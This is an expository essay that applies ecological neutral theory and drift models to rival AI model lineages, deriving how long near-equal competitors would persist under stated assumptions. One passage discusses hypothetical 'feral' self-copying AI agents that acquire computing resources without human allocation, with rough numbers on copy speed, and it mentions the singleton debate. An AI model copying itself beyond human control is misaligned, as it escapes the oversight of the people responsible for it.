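# Neutral theory and random drift among near-equivalent AI models

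## What neutral theory says and why it might apply to AI models

Neutral theory in ecology tries to explain why some species are common, others are rare and others have disappeared. Its best-known form comes from ecologist Stephen Hubbell's *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography* (2001). It assumes that species in a community are demographically equal, meaning that an individual of one species has the same chances of dying and of leaving offspring as an individual of any other. The abundance of each species therefore changes only by chance. Hardly any ecologists believe this of real species, and Hubbell calls the assumption of complete neutrality "patently false", but the theory matches some real communities surprisingly well. The same reasoning might apply to other near-equal competitors for a limited number of places, including rival AI models.

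### The puzzle of too many species

Neutral theory answers a puzzle created by an older principle, which *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states as "complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations do not interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, meaning roughly that they make their living in the same way, then one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin adds an "axiom of inequality", which holds that no two real processes are ever precisely equal, so one population will always multiply slightly faster and displace the other.

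Hardin's illustration is a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each depositor in proportion to their holdings. These withdrawals don't change the ratio between the accounts, but the difference in interest does, and eventually the second depositor owns everything. Hardin does not calculate how long this takes. Compounding the two rates yearly from equal deposits gives about 7,000 years before one account is twice the size of the other, and about 47,000 years before it holds 99 percent of the money. The two depositors would therefore coexist on any human timescale, though the takeover is quick on the geological scale Hardin had in mind.

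Nature seems to hold far more species than the exclusion principle allows, since competition for the same resources should leave only one. On Barro Colorado Island in Panama, researchers have counted and measured every tree in a 50-hectare plot (half a square kilometre) since 1982. *BCI 50-ha Plot Taxonomy* puts the number of kinds of tree found there over eight censuses at 328, though fewer were alive at any one time, and *Complete data from the Barro Colorado 50-ha plot* (2019) covers 423,617 individual trees. They all need light, water and much the same nutrients. The problem is even sharper in lakes. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that many species of drifting algae share water with little structure to divide up, and that nutrients run so short in summer that competition ought to be extremely severe.

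The traditional reply is that the species must differ in some way that nobody has noticed yet. That may often be right, but it is hard to test. Hardin admits this. If one species dies out, ecologists count the principle as confirmed, and if both survive, they look for the hidden difference. Sometimes they find very little. Morrow, in *Neutral and Niche Theory in Community Ecology*, describes two genera of North American damselfly. The genera differ as niche theory predicts, since one grows faster and the other is better at avoiding predators. Within each genus, however, the species are extremely alike, and several can live in the same lake.

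### Hubbell's assumptions

Hubbell asked what would follow if the hidden differences did not matter. His theory covers only species that compete for the same or similar resources, such as the trees in one forest. It leaves out other relations, such as those between predators and prey.

The community has a fixed number of places, all of them occupied. This number is the community size, N (Hubbell writes J). One species can therefore gain only what others lose, which is the zero-sum assumption. When an individual dies, the offspring of another individual takes its place. The parent is usually a local individual drawn at random, but with some probability the newcomer is a migrant from outside. Very occasionally the newcomer belongs to a new species, and the probability of this at each replacement is the speciation rate, ν. An individual's species does not affect its chance of dying or of being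 the parent.

Under these rules, the species' shares still change, which is called drift, because a finite number of random births and deaths never balances out exactly. The rules assume functional equivalence, which means that every individual has the same chance of reproducing, dying and being replaced, whatever its species.

Functional equivalence in neutral theory requires only that individuals have the same probabilities of birth, death and dispersal. Morrow separates this from the claims that all individuals are functionally identical and that their species share a niche, which people easily read into the term. Plants of two species may rely on different pollinators and still leave the same expected number of offspring, provided both pollinators are plentiful. The species' relative abundances would then drift despite this visible difference.

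Researchers disagree somewhat about how broadly to use the word "neutral". Hubbell would also apply it to a community in which rare species have an advantage, as long as all equally rare species have the same one. Azaele, Suweis and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics of Ecological Systems*, call such a model symmetric and keep "neutral" for the stricter case, though they note that some authors make no distinction. The stricter usage is safer for studying how long competitors last, because an advantage for rare competitors protects them from the losses that drift would cause.

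The migrants come from what Hubbell calls the metacommunity, which is all the similar individuals and species across a region, including those too far apart to compete with one another. The local community is the much smaller set that competes in one area. The metacommunity also drifts, but slowly because it is so large. It gains new species only through speciation. Migrants can bring back a species that has vanished from one forest, but only if it survives elsewhere in the metacommunity.

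### Where the theory came from

Much of the mathematics predates its use in ecology. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most genetic variation between organisms is neither helpful nor harmful, so chance rather than natural selection determines which variants spread. This is the neutral theory of molecular evolution, and according to Quanta Magazine's *How Neutral Theory Altered Ideas About Biodiversity*, Hubbell adapted it to whole species. *Neutral theory and community ecology* (Chave, 2004) traces the equations further back, to a 1958 paper by Moran and a model that Karlin and McGregor published in 1967. Both describe variation within a population of fixed size. They apply to ecology if "type" is read as "species", "population" as "community", and "mutation" as "speciation and immigration".

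Hubbell gives most of the credit to the theory of island biogeography, which Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson published in the 1960s. They explained the number of species on an island as a balance between arrivals from the mainland and local extinctions. Their model treats all species as interchangeable and counts only species, so a species with a million members is as likely to disappear as one with three, which cannot be right. Hubbell treated individuals, rather than species, as interchangeable. The theory then doesn't have to assume a species' risk of extinction, because the risk follows from how many individuals the species has.

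### Ten places, worked by hand

A community of ten individuals, five of species A and five of species B, is small enough to work through by hand. No migrants arrive and no new species appear. At each step, one individual dies at random, and one of the nine survivors, also chosen at random, produces the replacement.

A gains a place if a B dies (a 5 in 10 chance) and the newcomer's parent is an A (5 of the 9 survivors are). The probability of both is 5/10 × 5/9 = 25/90, or about 28 percent. B gains a place with the same probability. In the remaining 44 percent of cases, the newcomer belongs to the same species as the dead individual, so the counts stay the same. Chave gives the general formula, which reduces to this one when speciation is zero. The table shows one possible run.

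| Replacement | Dies | Newcomer | Places held by A | Places held by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | B | A | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | A | A | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | B | A | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | A | B | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | B | A | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | B | A | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | B | A | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | B | A | 10 | 0 |

Most runs last much longer than this one, but a run can end only with A in all ten places or B in all ten.

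After the seventh replacement, one B is left. It dies at the next step with probability 1 in 10, and the species is then gone because every survivor is an A. B climbs back to two with probability 9/10 × 1/9, which is also 1 in 10. So even now the rules neither disadvantage B nor push it back towards five. Because gains and losses are equally likely at every point, a species' expected share stays constant, and its chance of taking over the whole community equals its current share. That chance was 50 percent for each species at the start of this run and 10 percent for B after the seventh step. After the eighth step no B remains to be a parent, so the community cannot bring the species back on its own.

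Something like this may have happened in real experiments. Hardin describes more than a decade of experiments in which Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but which one survived varied, even under conditions as constant as Park could make them. Hardin thought the interpretation far from clear, and the result does not show that the two species were equal. It does show that it can be certain that only one species will survive without it being certain which.

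Random drift usually changes the makeup of a small population more than that of a large one. Quanta Magazine gives the example of ten birds, eight brown, one red and one green, and a storm that happens to kill six of the brown ones. Brown birds fall from 80 percent of the flock to 50 percent. In a flock of a hundred with 98 brown birds, a storm that kills sixty brown birds only reduces their share from 98 percent to 95 percent.

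Hubbell explains how a forest can hold many species even though drift destroys diversity. In his account, all species eventually die out. But in a metacommunity with enormous numbers of individuals, most species that become even moderately common take millions to tens of millions of years to do so, and speciation replaces the ones that are lost. Niche differences are therefore not essential to coexistence, if coexistence means lasting for geologically significant lengths of time.

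### A baseline more than a description

Neutral theory can be useful even if its main assumption is false. Many ecologists use it as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the data must rule out before anyone can claim that differences between species matter. In *Null versus neutral models*, Gotelli and McGill place it second among three levels of explanation: random sampling alone, sampling with drift, and sampling with drift and real advantages. They suspect that drift is always present, so the interesting question is whether anything else is happening and whether it dominates.

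Some supporters of neutral theory have been criticized for treating it as a literal account of how communities form. *The case for ecological neutral theory* (Rosindell, Hubbell and colleagues, 2012) argues that nobody can use the theory as a null hypothesis and an approximation at the same time. A poor fit is informative when testing for advantages, but it makes the theory less useful for forecasting.

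The theory is weak as a literal description because it requires species that differ in many traits to have trade-offs that cancel out exactly. *Different but equal* argues that this is extremely unlikely, since variation over time or space, or random differences in performance, is enough to destroy the equality. Chave thinks strict equality among individuals has little empirical support, but that species in stable communities do have equal average fitness. The biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues use the term "neutral syndrome" for the mistake of rejecting selection merely because chance could have produced the same pattern. Quanta Magazine quotes Leroi's hunch that better tests will show neutral forces are not that important, at least in culture and among Amazon trees.

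### The question about AI models

Suppose several developers' most capable AI models become so similar that users have little reason to prefer one over another. Call each model and its successors a lineage. Competitive exclusion predicts that a lineage that is even slightly better will eventually take all the users, while neutral theory predicts that if none is better, their shares of users will change at random and lineages will disappear by chance.

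Converging models would behave neutrally only if each lineage had the same chance of gaining and losing places. Equal test scores do not establish this, because two models with identical scores may differ in price or in how many products come with them already installed. Conversely, models with quite different strengths could be functionally equivalent, like the two plants with different pollinators.

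If AI models did behave neutrally, how fast chance reduced their number would depend almost entirely on what the places are and how many of them are independent. A species can vanish within a handful of replacements in the ten-place community, but takes millions of years to vanish in a large metacommunity.

If the models are only nearly equal, displacement could be slow enough for several of them to last a long time, as Hardin's bank example suggests. Lake, Hubbell and Borda de Agua (2008) also cite earlier work in ecology suggesting that exclusion is much slower when offspring cannot reach every open site. Almost nobody has applied neutral theory directly to AI models, so most conclusions about them have to come from calculations based on stated assumptions, with ecology as a guide to what can go wrong.

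The answers bear on a debate about who will hold power once AI systems are very capable. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government could be a singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that an AI could also be one after an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvement. The alternative is multipolarity, in which several AI systems, or the actors behind them, hold comparable power. People who hope for or fear multipolarity need to know whether it can last and, if not, how long it would persist, since they would plan differently for ten years than for ten thousand.

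Hardin saw the same issue in economics. He wrote that unrestrained competition ends with one victor, which is why competitors form cartels or make their products slightly different, and why societies pass laws against monopoly. But a monopoly is much less powerful than a singleton. A lineage could fill every place in a market and still be unable to stop a new entrant or a government from taking those places away.

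## What counts as an individual, a birth and a death when the species are AI models

In a forest, an individual is a tree, a place is the patch of light and soil it occupies, and a generation is roughly a tree's lifetime. AI models have no such obvious units. Depending on how a place is defined, the same market could have tens of thousands of places or hundreds of millions, and every estimate of how long its lineages would last changes with that number.

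### The lineage as the species

The species is the easier unit to define. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. Learning within a single training run counts as development, like the growth of an embryo. Reproduction happens when a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further, often for a narrower purpose), distils it (trains another model to imitate it) or builds the next generation from it. The descendant may inherit the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or only its architecture, training recipe or data.

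Dalla Riva also works out when such a population would follow the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of drift. In that process, each generation replaces the last all at once, and each new member copies a parent drawn from the old generation. Models would have to stay unchanged while in use and pass on their traits to their descendants, and their chance of becoming parents would have to depend only on performance, not on how common they were. If they also performed equally well, only drift would remain. Dalla Riva bred very small language models under these rules, and 96 percent of the changes due to selection fell inside a band that should hold 95 percent. But the experiment imposed the rules, so it cannot show that markets follow them, and Dalla Riva finds the assumptions less plausible for commercial language models.

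Model families only partly resemble biological ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and compared descriptive data such as licences, languages and tags. Related models were more alike than random pairs, so there is inheritance. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child, because developers make changes quickly and in the same direction, for instance from many languages towards English only.

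Developers also borrow from one another, and Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that this mixes their models' lines of descent. It is therefore safer to define a lineage by the places it holds than by what it inherits. If a developer replaces a model and the customers stay, the lineage continues, even if the old and new models share no weights.

Dalla Riva counts each trained model as one organism. This works for studying which traits spread but not for studying shares, since one model may serve millions of people and another nobody. Other ecological work on AI has different aims, such as *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which uses population and ecosystem models to derive three indicators of risk. To track shares, the individual has to be something a lineage can have more or fewer of.

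### Three things a place could be

The table sets out three candidates. The sizes are orders of magnitude, and the generation lengths are mostly assumptions.

| | Running copies | Customers or contracts | Self-copying agents (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | Chips that can run one copy | One customer's current choice of model | Computing resources that an agent has obtained |
| Birth | An operator loads a model | A customer chooses a model | An agent copies itself |
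| Death | The operator unloads it | The contract ends or the customer reconsiders | The agent loses its resources or someone deletes it |
| Who decides | Cloud firms and AI developers | Customers, employers, governments and whoever sets the defaults | No human allocates the places |
| N | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens of millions to a billion | Tens to hundreds of thousands |
| Generation | One to five years | Months to ten years | Minutes to months |

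The range for running copies comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. At the end of 2025 these chips provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Running one large open model, they could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) per second, depending on the length of the requests. The estimate assumes that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second, so the chips could serve at most 14 million to 570 million requests at once.

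Those requests share weights, however. Epoch AI groups the chips into about 48,000 racks, and in its calculation each rack reads one set of weights for all the requests it serves. N is therefore about 48,000 if a copy means a set of weights, but it can be thousands of times larger if a copy means a conversation, even though the hardware and workload are the same.

The length of a generation is just as hard to define. A replacement contributes to drift only if another lineage could have won the place, so a generation should be the time until an operator might really give the chips to a different lineage. If that happens when a rental contract ends or the hardware wears out, one to five years is a reasonable guess. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about half a minute at 35 tokens per second, but it doesn't count as a generation if the next request automatically goes to the same model. Nor does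 a developer's replacement of its own model every few months, because the chips were never open to other lineages.

Counting customers also gives large numbers. Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers at about 30 million and cites a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI daily. That implies about 14 million daily users in one profession, and the general public could bring the total to hundreds of millions. A customer who renews without considering alternatives has not made a new choice. If a tenth of customers seriously reconsider each month, a generation lasts ten months, and if a tenth do so each year, it lasts ten years.

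Self-copying agents are hypothetical. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development so far to domestication, in which breeders keep the animals whose traits they want. They contrast this with AIs that "go feral" by reproducing without human supervision and competing directly for resources. They doubt that ordinary market competition would make AIs selfish, but agree that superintelligent feral AIs could gravely endanger human societies.

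The number of such agents would depend on how much computing capacity they could obtain. A thousandth of the capacity in Epoch AI's estimate would support at most 14,000 to 570,000 of them, if each used as much as one conversation. Copying could be quick, since a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer the 500 gigabytes of weights in Epoch AI's example in under seven minutes. Once the agents had filled the available capacity, though, the length of a generation would depend on how long a copy survived, which could be months.

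Drift can occur even when buyers have reasons for their choices, because it only requires that those reasons favour no lineage on average. One company may pick a model because its new manager used it before, and another because a salesperson called while it was deciding. Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that ranks evolving populations partly by how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Neutral competition lies at the accidental end. If the models do differ, buyers who compare them carefully would move the market away from that end.

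### How many of the choices are independent

N sets the speed of drift only if the places refill independently. Otherwise, N must be replaced by the effective population size (Nₑ), which is the size of an ideal Wright–Fisher population that would drift equally fast. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* traces this correction to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1931. Wright noted that some parents leave far more surviving offspring than others, so a population can drift as if it were much smaller than it is.

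Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, apply the idea to choices that people copy from one another. For a population of constant size, the formula is

Nₑ = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. A person's "offspring" are the people in the next generation who copy that person's choice. For AI models, a place's offspring are the places in the next generation that take their model from it. The average must be one, since N is constant. When every place is equally likely to serve as a parent, σ² is also about one, and the effective size is about equal to N.

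*Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* (Mergeay, 2024) gives almost the same relation, N = Nₑ × σ², for organisms with a single set of genes. Conservation biologists often use a different one, Nₑ = (4N − 2) / (σ² + 2), because most animals carry two sets. The single-set version is the right one for a place that holds one model at a time.

Suppose that a million people use AI at work, and that 20 organisations each choose the model for 50,000 of them. Each organisation makes its choice by copying one current user at random. Barring a coincidence, 20 users then have 50,000 offspring each and the other 999,980 have none. The variance is the average of the squared numbers minus the square of the mean:

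σ² = (20 × 50,000²) / 1,000,000 − 1 = 49,999

Dividing 999,999 by 49,999 gives an effective size of 20, so drift is as strong among the million users as it would be among twenty. Deffner and colleagues prove that, in general, the effective size equals the number of individuals whom others can copy.

The number of independent choices, Nₑ, has a large effect on how far shares move. If a lineage holds half the places, the typical random change in its share over one generation (the standard deviation) is √(0.25 / Nₑ). That is about 11 percentage points with 20 independent choices and 0.05 points with a million.

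Organisations of this size exist. Epoch AI mentions that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. A company like that could sign one contract for everybody, or it could let each team choose its own model, which would raise the effective population size.

Blocks of users also differ in size, so the effective size is roughly one divided by the sum of the squared fractions of users that each decision controls. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives a biological example with ten parents and 75 offspring. If one parent leaves 50, another leaves 25 and the rest leave none, the effective size is 1.8, which matches 1 / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²).

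The largest decisions contribute most to the sum of squares. If a single default setting determines which model half of all users get, the effective size cannot exceed 4, however many people make up the other half. If five cloud firms each decide for a tenth of users and everyone else chooses alone, the effective size is about 20. Five is a plausible number of very large cloud operators, since Epoch AI singles out Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but the one-tenth share is an assumption. Large buyers may also compare models more carefully than individuals do, so their choices could be less random. The effective size measures how large the chance swings would be if the choices were neutral, but it cannot establish that they are.

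Effective size also depends on who influences whom. In simulations of 1,000 people, Deffner and colleagues found that it was much lower in networks with a few very well-connected people and somewhat above 1,000 in networks of tight local clusters. They also stress that each trait has its own effective size, even within one population. The market for coding models could therefore drift at a different speed from the market for chat assistants, although many of the same people use both.

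Effective size is a poor guide to how many variants survive when people care how popular a choice is. When simulated people strongly preferred rare variants, the effective size fell, yet more variants survived than under random copying. Customers who sought out minor suppliers could similarly keep many lineages going. Such a market would not be strictly neutral, because rare lineages would have an advantage.

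N matters as well as effective size. As Mergeay explains, a new variant's chance of taking over depends on N, while the time this takes depends on Nₑ. A neutral lineage that starts with one place out of a million has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with all of them, even if only 20 choices are independent. Mergeay also calculates that in a population of 100 with an effective size of 100, a single new gene variant lasts 18.6 generations on average before it disappears. With 1,000 individuals and the same effective size, it lasts 2.8 generations, because it starts out rarer.

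In communities that refill one place at a time, like the ten-place example, members differ in how long they live as well as in how often they reproduce. This raises σ² to about 2, so these communities drift about twice as fast per generation as a Wright–Fisher population with the same N.

### Growth and the zero-sum assumption

The zero-sum assumption requires a fixed number of places, but AI capacity is growing fast. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

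Under such growth the zero-sum assumption still holds for shares, which always add up to 100 percent, but not for absolute numbers. A lineage that goes from 30 of 100 places to 69 of 460 has more than doubled in size but lost half its share. In a community of fixed size, the same fall in share would have meant losing 15 of its 30 places.

Whether the lost share matters depends on what a lineage needs to survive. If customers are content with an older model, a developer can survive on a small share of a growing market. If the developer has to match the largest training runs, a small share may not be enough, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer whose business grows 2.3-fold a year would struggle to keep up, although cheaper computing closes some of the gap.

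At any one moment, places can still be scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, and thought a shortage likely. During a shortage, running one model takes chips away from another. Competition for customers is less zero-sum, because someone can subscribe to two models at once, so one lineage can gain a customer without its rival losing one.

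Growth also slows drift. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* explains that the diversity a population loses in each generation is inversely proportional to its size, so the smallest generations account for most of the loss. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 individuals ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size over the whole period is only about 92. In a growing population, each generation adds less drift than the one before.

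Suppose a market starts with 20 independent choices and a generation lasts one year. Measure diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn places belong to different lineages. If the number of choices stays at 20, drift removes an average of 5 percent of the remaining diversity each year, or 40 percent over ten years. If the number grows 4.6 times a year, drift removes 5 percent in the first year, 1.1 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the third. The total loss never exceeds about 6.5 percent while the growth continues, so chance would practically stop eliminating sizable lineages.

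But this happens only if the number of independent choices grows. If the same 20 organisations each run 4.6 times as many copies, the effective size stays at 20 and drift continues at its old speed. Computing capacity figures can't be used to tell this apart from growth through new customers who choose for themselves. When growth ends, the remaining lineages go back to drifting at a speed set by the effective size at that point.

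### Drift in what a model contains

Drift can also happen inside a single lineage, when developers train each model on text or images that its predecessor produced. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) shows that a simple version of this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, where the individuals are training samples and the variants are items of knowledge, such as facts or skills.

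Gilestro's simulation has 1,000 items, a few common and most rare. Each generation draws 200 samples from the parent model, and the child's knowledge consists of the items in those samples, in the same proportions. A rare item that isn't drawn is lost. On average, diversity shrinks by one part in 200 per generation, which would halve it in about 138 generations.

Adding real data to each generation works like immigration. If m is the number of real samples per generation and they are a small minority, the lineage settles at about 2m / (2m + 1) of the diversity in the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of that diversity and ten keep 95 percent, no matter how many samples come from the parent model. Protecting a particular rare item takes many more. For an item that makes up one in 10,000 real samples, it takes roughly 10,000 real samples per generation, and even then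 chance can remove it.

Trained networks follow the same pattern less exactly. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits of 30 kinds (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then trained each new copy only on its predecessor's drawings. After fifteen generations, the copies drew only one kind. When about 10 percent of each generation's training data was real digits, they kept drawing all 30. The image generator collapsed faster than the simple model predicts because it exaggerated whatever was already common. Networks that generated sequences collapsed more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen.

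These results answer a different question from the one about rival lineages. Gilestro's generations are rounds of retraining and the population size is a number of samples, so neither figure measures how fast developers lose customers. A model could forget most of its rare knowledge while its share of users stayed the same.

Still, changes in content could affect how equivalent competing lineages are. Lineages that train only on their own output would lose different content by chance and grow apart, while those that learn from one another's output, or that developers repeatedly merge, may grow more alike and could become closer to functionally equivalent.

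## How fast chance alone reduces the number of equal models

Even if all lineages were functionally equivalent, chance would eventually leave one of them holding every place. The time this takes depends on the number of independent places and the length of a generation, and two standard models of drift are enough to calculate it. Neither model includes new lineages or lasting advantages.

### The Moran process

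The ten-place community followed the Moran process, in which one random place at a time falls vacant and takes the lineage of another randomly chosen place. *Species abundances and lifetimes* (Pigolotti and Cencini, 2013) uses the same rules for an ecological community but adds a small probability that the newcomer belongs to a new species. Here that probability is zero. In a market, a place might fall vacant when a customer's contract runs out, and that customer would then copy another customer's choice. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* (Blythe and McKane) also allows the departing individual to be the parent, which makes little difference unless the number of places, N, is very small. A generation is N replacements, though Blythe and McKane note that geneticists often use the word for a single replacement.

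As in the ten-place example, a lineage's chance of ending up with every place equals its current share. This follows because its expected number of places never changes. Suppose it holds n of the N places now and will finish with all N with probability Π, or else with none. Its expected final number is N × Π, which must equal n, so Π = n/N. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that such neutral results typically do not depend on the details of the process, although the time the process takes does.

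*Perpetual integrals convergence and extinctions in population dynamics* (2017) proves that, in the approximation that treats shares as continuous, one lineage takes over in finite time with probability one, and the others disappear one at a time.

### How long two lineages last

Four places, two held by A and two by B, are few enough to solve by hand. A replacement changes the count only if the vacant place and the parent belong to different lineages. The parent is one of three survivors, two of which belong to the other lineage, so the probability is 2/3 and the first change takes 1.5 replacements on average. The split is then three to one. From there the probability of a change is 1/2, so the next one takes two replacements on average. Half the time it eliminates the smaller lineage, and half the time it restores the even split and the contest starts again. If t is the expected total from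 an even split, then

t = 1.5 + 2 + t/2

which gives t = 7 replacements, or 1.75 generations.

Danino, Kessler and Shnerb (2016), in *Stability of two-species communities*, apply this reasoning to any N. Let T(n) be the expected number of generations until one lineage is gone, when the first holds n places. Each replacement takes 1/N of a generation. With probability F it moves the count up or down by one, each equally likely, and otherwise it changes nothing:

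T(n) = 1/N + (1 − F) T(n) + F × ½[T(n − 1) + T(n + 1)]

where F = 2n(N − n) / [N(N − 1)]. When N is large, F is close to 2x(1 − x), where x = n/N is the first lineage's share, and the equation becomes

T″(x) = −N / [x(1 − x)]

T is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, because the contest is already over there. The solution is

T(x) = −N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

Differentiating the bracket twice confirms this, since it gives 1/x + 1/(1 − x), which is 1/[x(1 − x)]. Danino and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations of a community of 100, and the averages matched. The result is older than their paper, and *Structural Drift* credits the neutral times to the geneticists Kimura and Ohta.

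When two lineages start with equal shares, T is N ln 2, or about 0.69N generations. T falls slowly as the starting shares become more unequal. At 90 to 10 it is still 0.33N, nearly half as long, because the smaller lineage often recovers before it disappears.

The smooth formula overstates the time in very small communities. For four places it gives 2.8 generations, while the exact answer is 1.75. For ten it gives 6.9, while the exact answer is 5.8, or 58 replacements. At N = 1,000 the error is about 0.2 percent.

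The smooth formula predicts that a newcomer with a single place will vanish or take over in about ln N + 1 generations. The exact sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1), which is closer to ln N + 0.58. With a million places, the exact sum is about 14 generations, compared with 690,000 for two equal lineages. Nearly all newcomers vanish early, but the few that take over need far longer, N − 1 generations on average, according to *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012).

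These times assume that any place can copy any other. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) compares this with a ring in which each place competes only with its two neighbours. A newcomer's chance of winning is still 1/N, but winning takes much longer because the two lineages compete only where their territories meet. With 1,000 places, a newcomer that wins takes about 167,000 generations on the ring, calculated from the paper's transition probabilities, compared with 999 when any place can copy any other. Equal lineages could also last longer if customers copied only close contacts.

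### The Wright–Fisher convention

In the Wright–Fisher process, which refills all N places at once, shares drift half as fast per generation as in the Moran process. The chance of winning is the same, but all the times double, so two equal lineages last about 1.39N generations. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* shows this doubling for a newcomer that wins, which takes N(N − 1) replacements (N − 1 generations) to do so in the Moran process and about 2(N − 1) generations in the Wright–Fisher process.

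Effective size is defined by the Wright–Fisher model, so it goes into the doubled formula. If 20 organisations all chose a model on the same day each year, two equal lineages would coexist for about 28 years on average. If the organisations instead chose at random moments, averaging one choice each per year, the lineages would coexist for about 14 years. This factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about how many choices in a real market are independent.

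### Three or more lineages

The two-lineage result extends to any number of lineages, because all of a lineage's rivals can be treated as one. Baxter, Blythe and McKane use this in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model* to calculate the average time a lineage with share p takes to win, counting only the histories in which it does win. In Moran generations, this average is −N(1 − p) ln(1 − p) / p, half the paper's value in Wright–Fisher generations. It is 0.69N for a lineage with half the places and 0.95N for one with a tenth.

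The lineage wins with probability p. Multiplying its time by that probability and adding up over all the lineages gives the expected time until only one remains:

T = −N Σ (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)

With two lineages, this reduces to the earlier formula. Baxter and colleagues also give the expected time of each earlier loss. The table applies their formula to lineages that start with equal shares and gives times in multiples of N generations.

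| Lineages at the start | Five left | Four left | Three left | Two left | One left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | | | 0.69 |
| 3 | | | | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 4 | | | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

Six lineages take only about a third longer than two to fall to one. Even if every place began with its own lineage, the expected time would be N − 1 generations. A market that starts with a larger number of equal competitors therefore doesn't take much longer to lose all but one of them.

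Early losses come quickly because each of six equal lineages starts with only a sixth of the places, and any one of the six can die out first. When two lineages are left, they hold all the places between them, so one has to lose its whole share, including what it gained from the others. This last loss takes 0.50N of the 0.91N generations.

Unequal starting shares influence the order in which lineages disappear but don't determine it. If three lineages start with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the places, Baxter and colleagues' formula for the probability of each sequence of losses gives the smallest a 51 percent chance of disappearing first and the middle one a 33 percent chance. The largest is the most likely to be the last one left, but it still has a 16 percent chance of disappearing first. On average, the first loss comes after 0.25N generations and the second after 0.77N.

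### The times in months and years

Nobody has measured the number of independent places in a market for AI models, so the sizes and generation lengths below are assumptions. The times are for the Moran process, and they would be twice as long under the Wright–Fisher convention.

| Independent places (N) | Generation | Two equal lineages, until one is left | Six equal lineages, until one is left | Newcomer with one place, until it wins or vanishes |
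|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One month | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 months |
| 20 | One year | 14 years | 18 years | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 | One month | 58 years | 76 years | 7.5 months |
| 1,000 | One year | 690 years | 910 years | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | One month | 58,000 years | 76,000 years | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | One year | 690,000 years | 910,000 years | 14 years |

With a million independent choices, drift between sizeable lineages is too slow to matter on any human timescale. With a thousand, it takes at least a working lifetime, and it is quick only with a few dozen. Chance would eliminate one of two equal lineages within 50 years on average only if there were fewer than about 72 independent choices with yearly generations, or about 870 with monthly ones.

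Which row applies depends on the number of independent choosers, which can be far smaller than the number of users. Epoch AI's figures implied that about 14 million software engineers used AI daily. If each chose independently about once a year, two equal lineages would coexist for nearly ten million years on average. If 20 employers chose for all of them at the same rate, the average would be 14 years.

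Drift could remove a competitor or two within a lifetime even if it is too slow to produce a single winner in that time. With 1,000 places and monthly generations, six equal lineages take 76 years to fall to one, but the first disappears after about seven. The average number remaining, calculated from Baxter and colleagues' formulas, is 5.0 after eight years, 2.1 after 42 years and 1.3 after 83 years.

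### How much single histories vary

According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), the variance of such times is usually high, and very high for neutral lineages. Kessler and Shnerb (2023), in *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes*, give the whole distribution for two lineages that start equal. Its standard deviation works out to 0.51N generations, almost three quarters of the mean. (Their printed variance formula gives a much smaller number, but it doesn't follow from their distribution.) Half of all histories end within 0.55N generations, and the middle 90 percent end between 0.18N and 1.70N, a nearly tenfold range.

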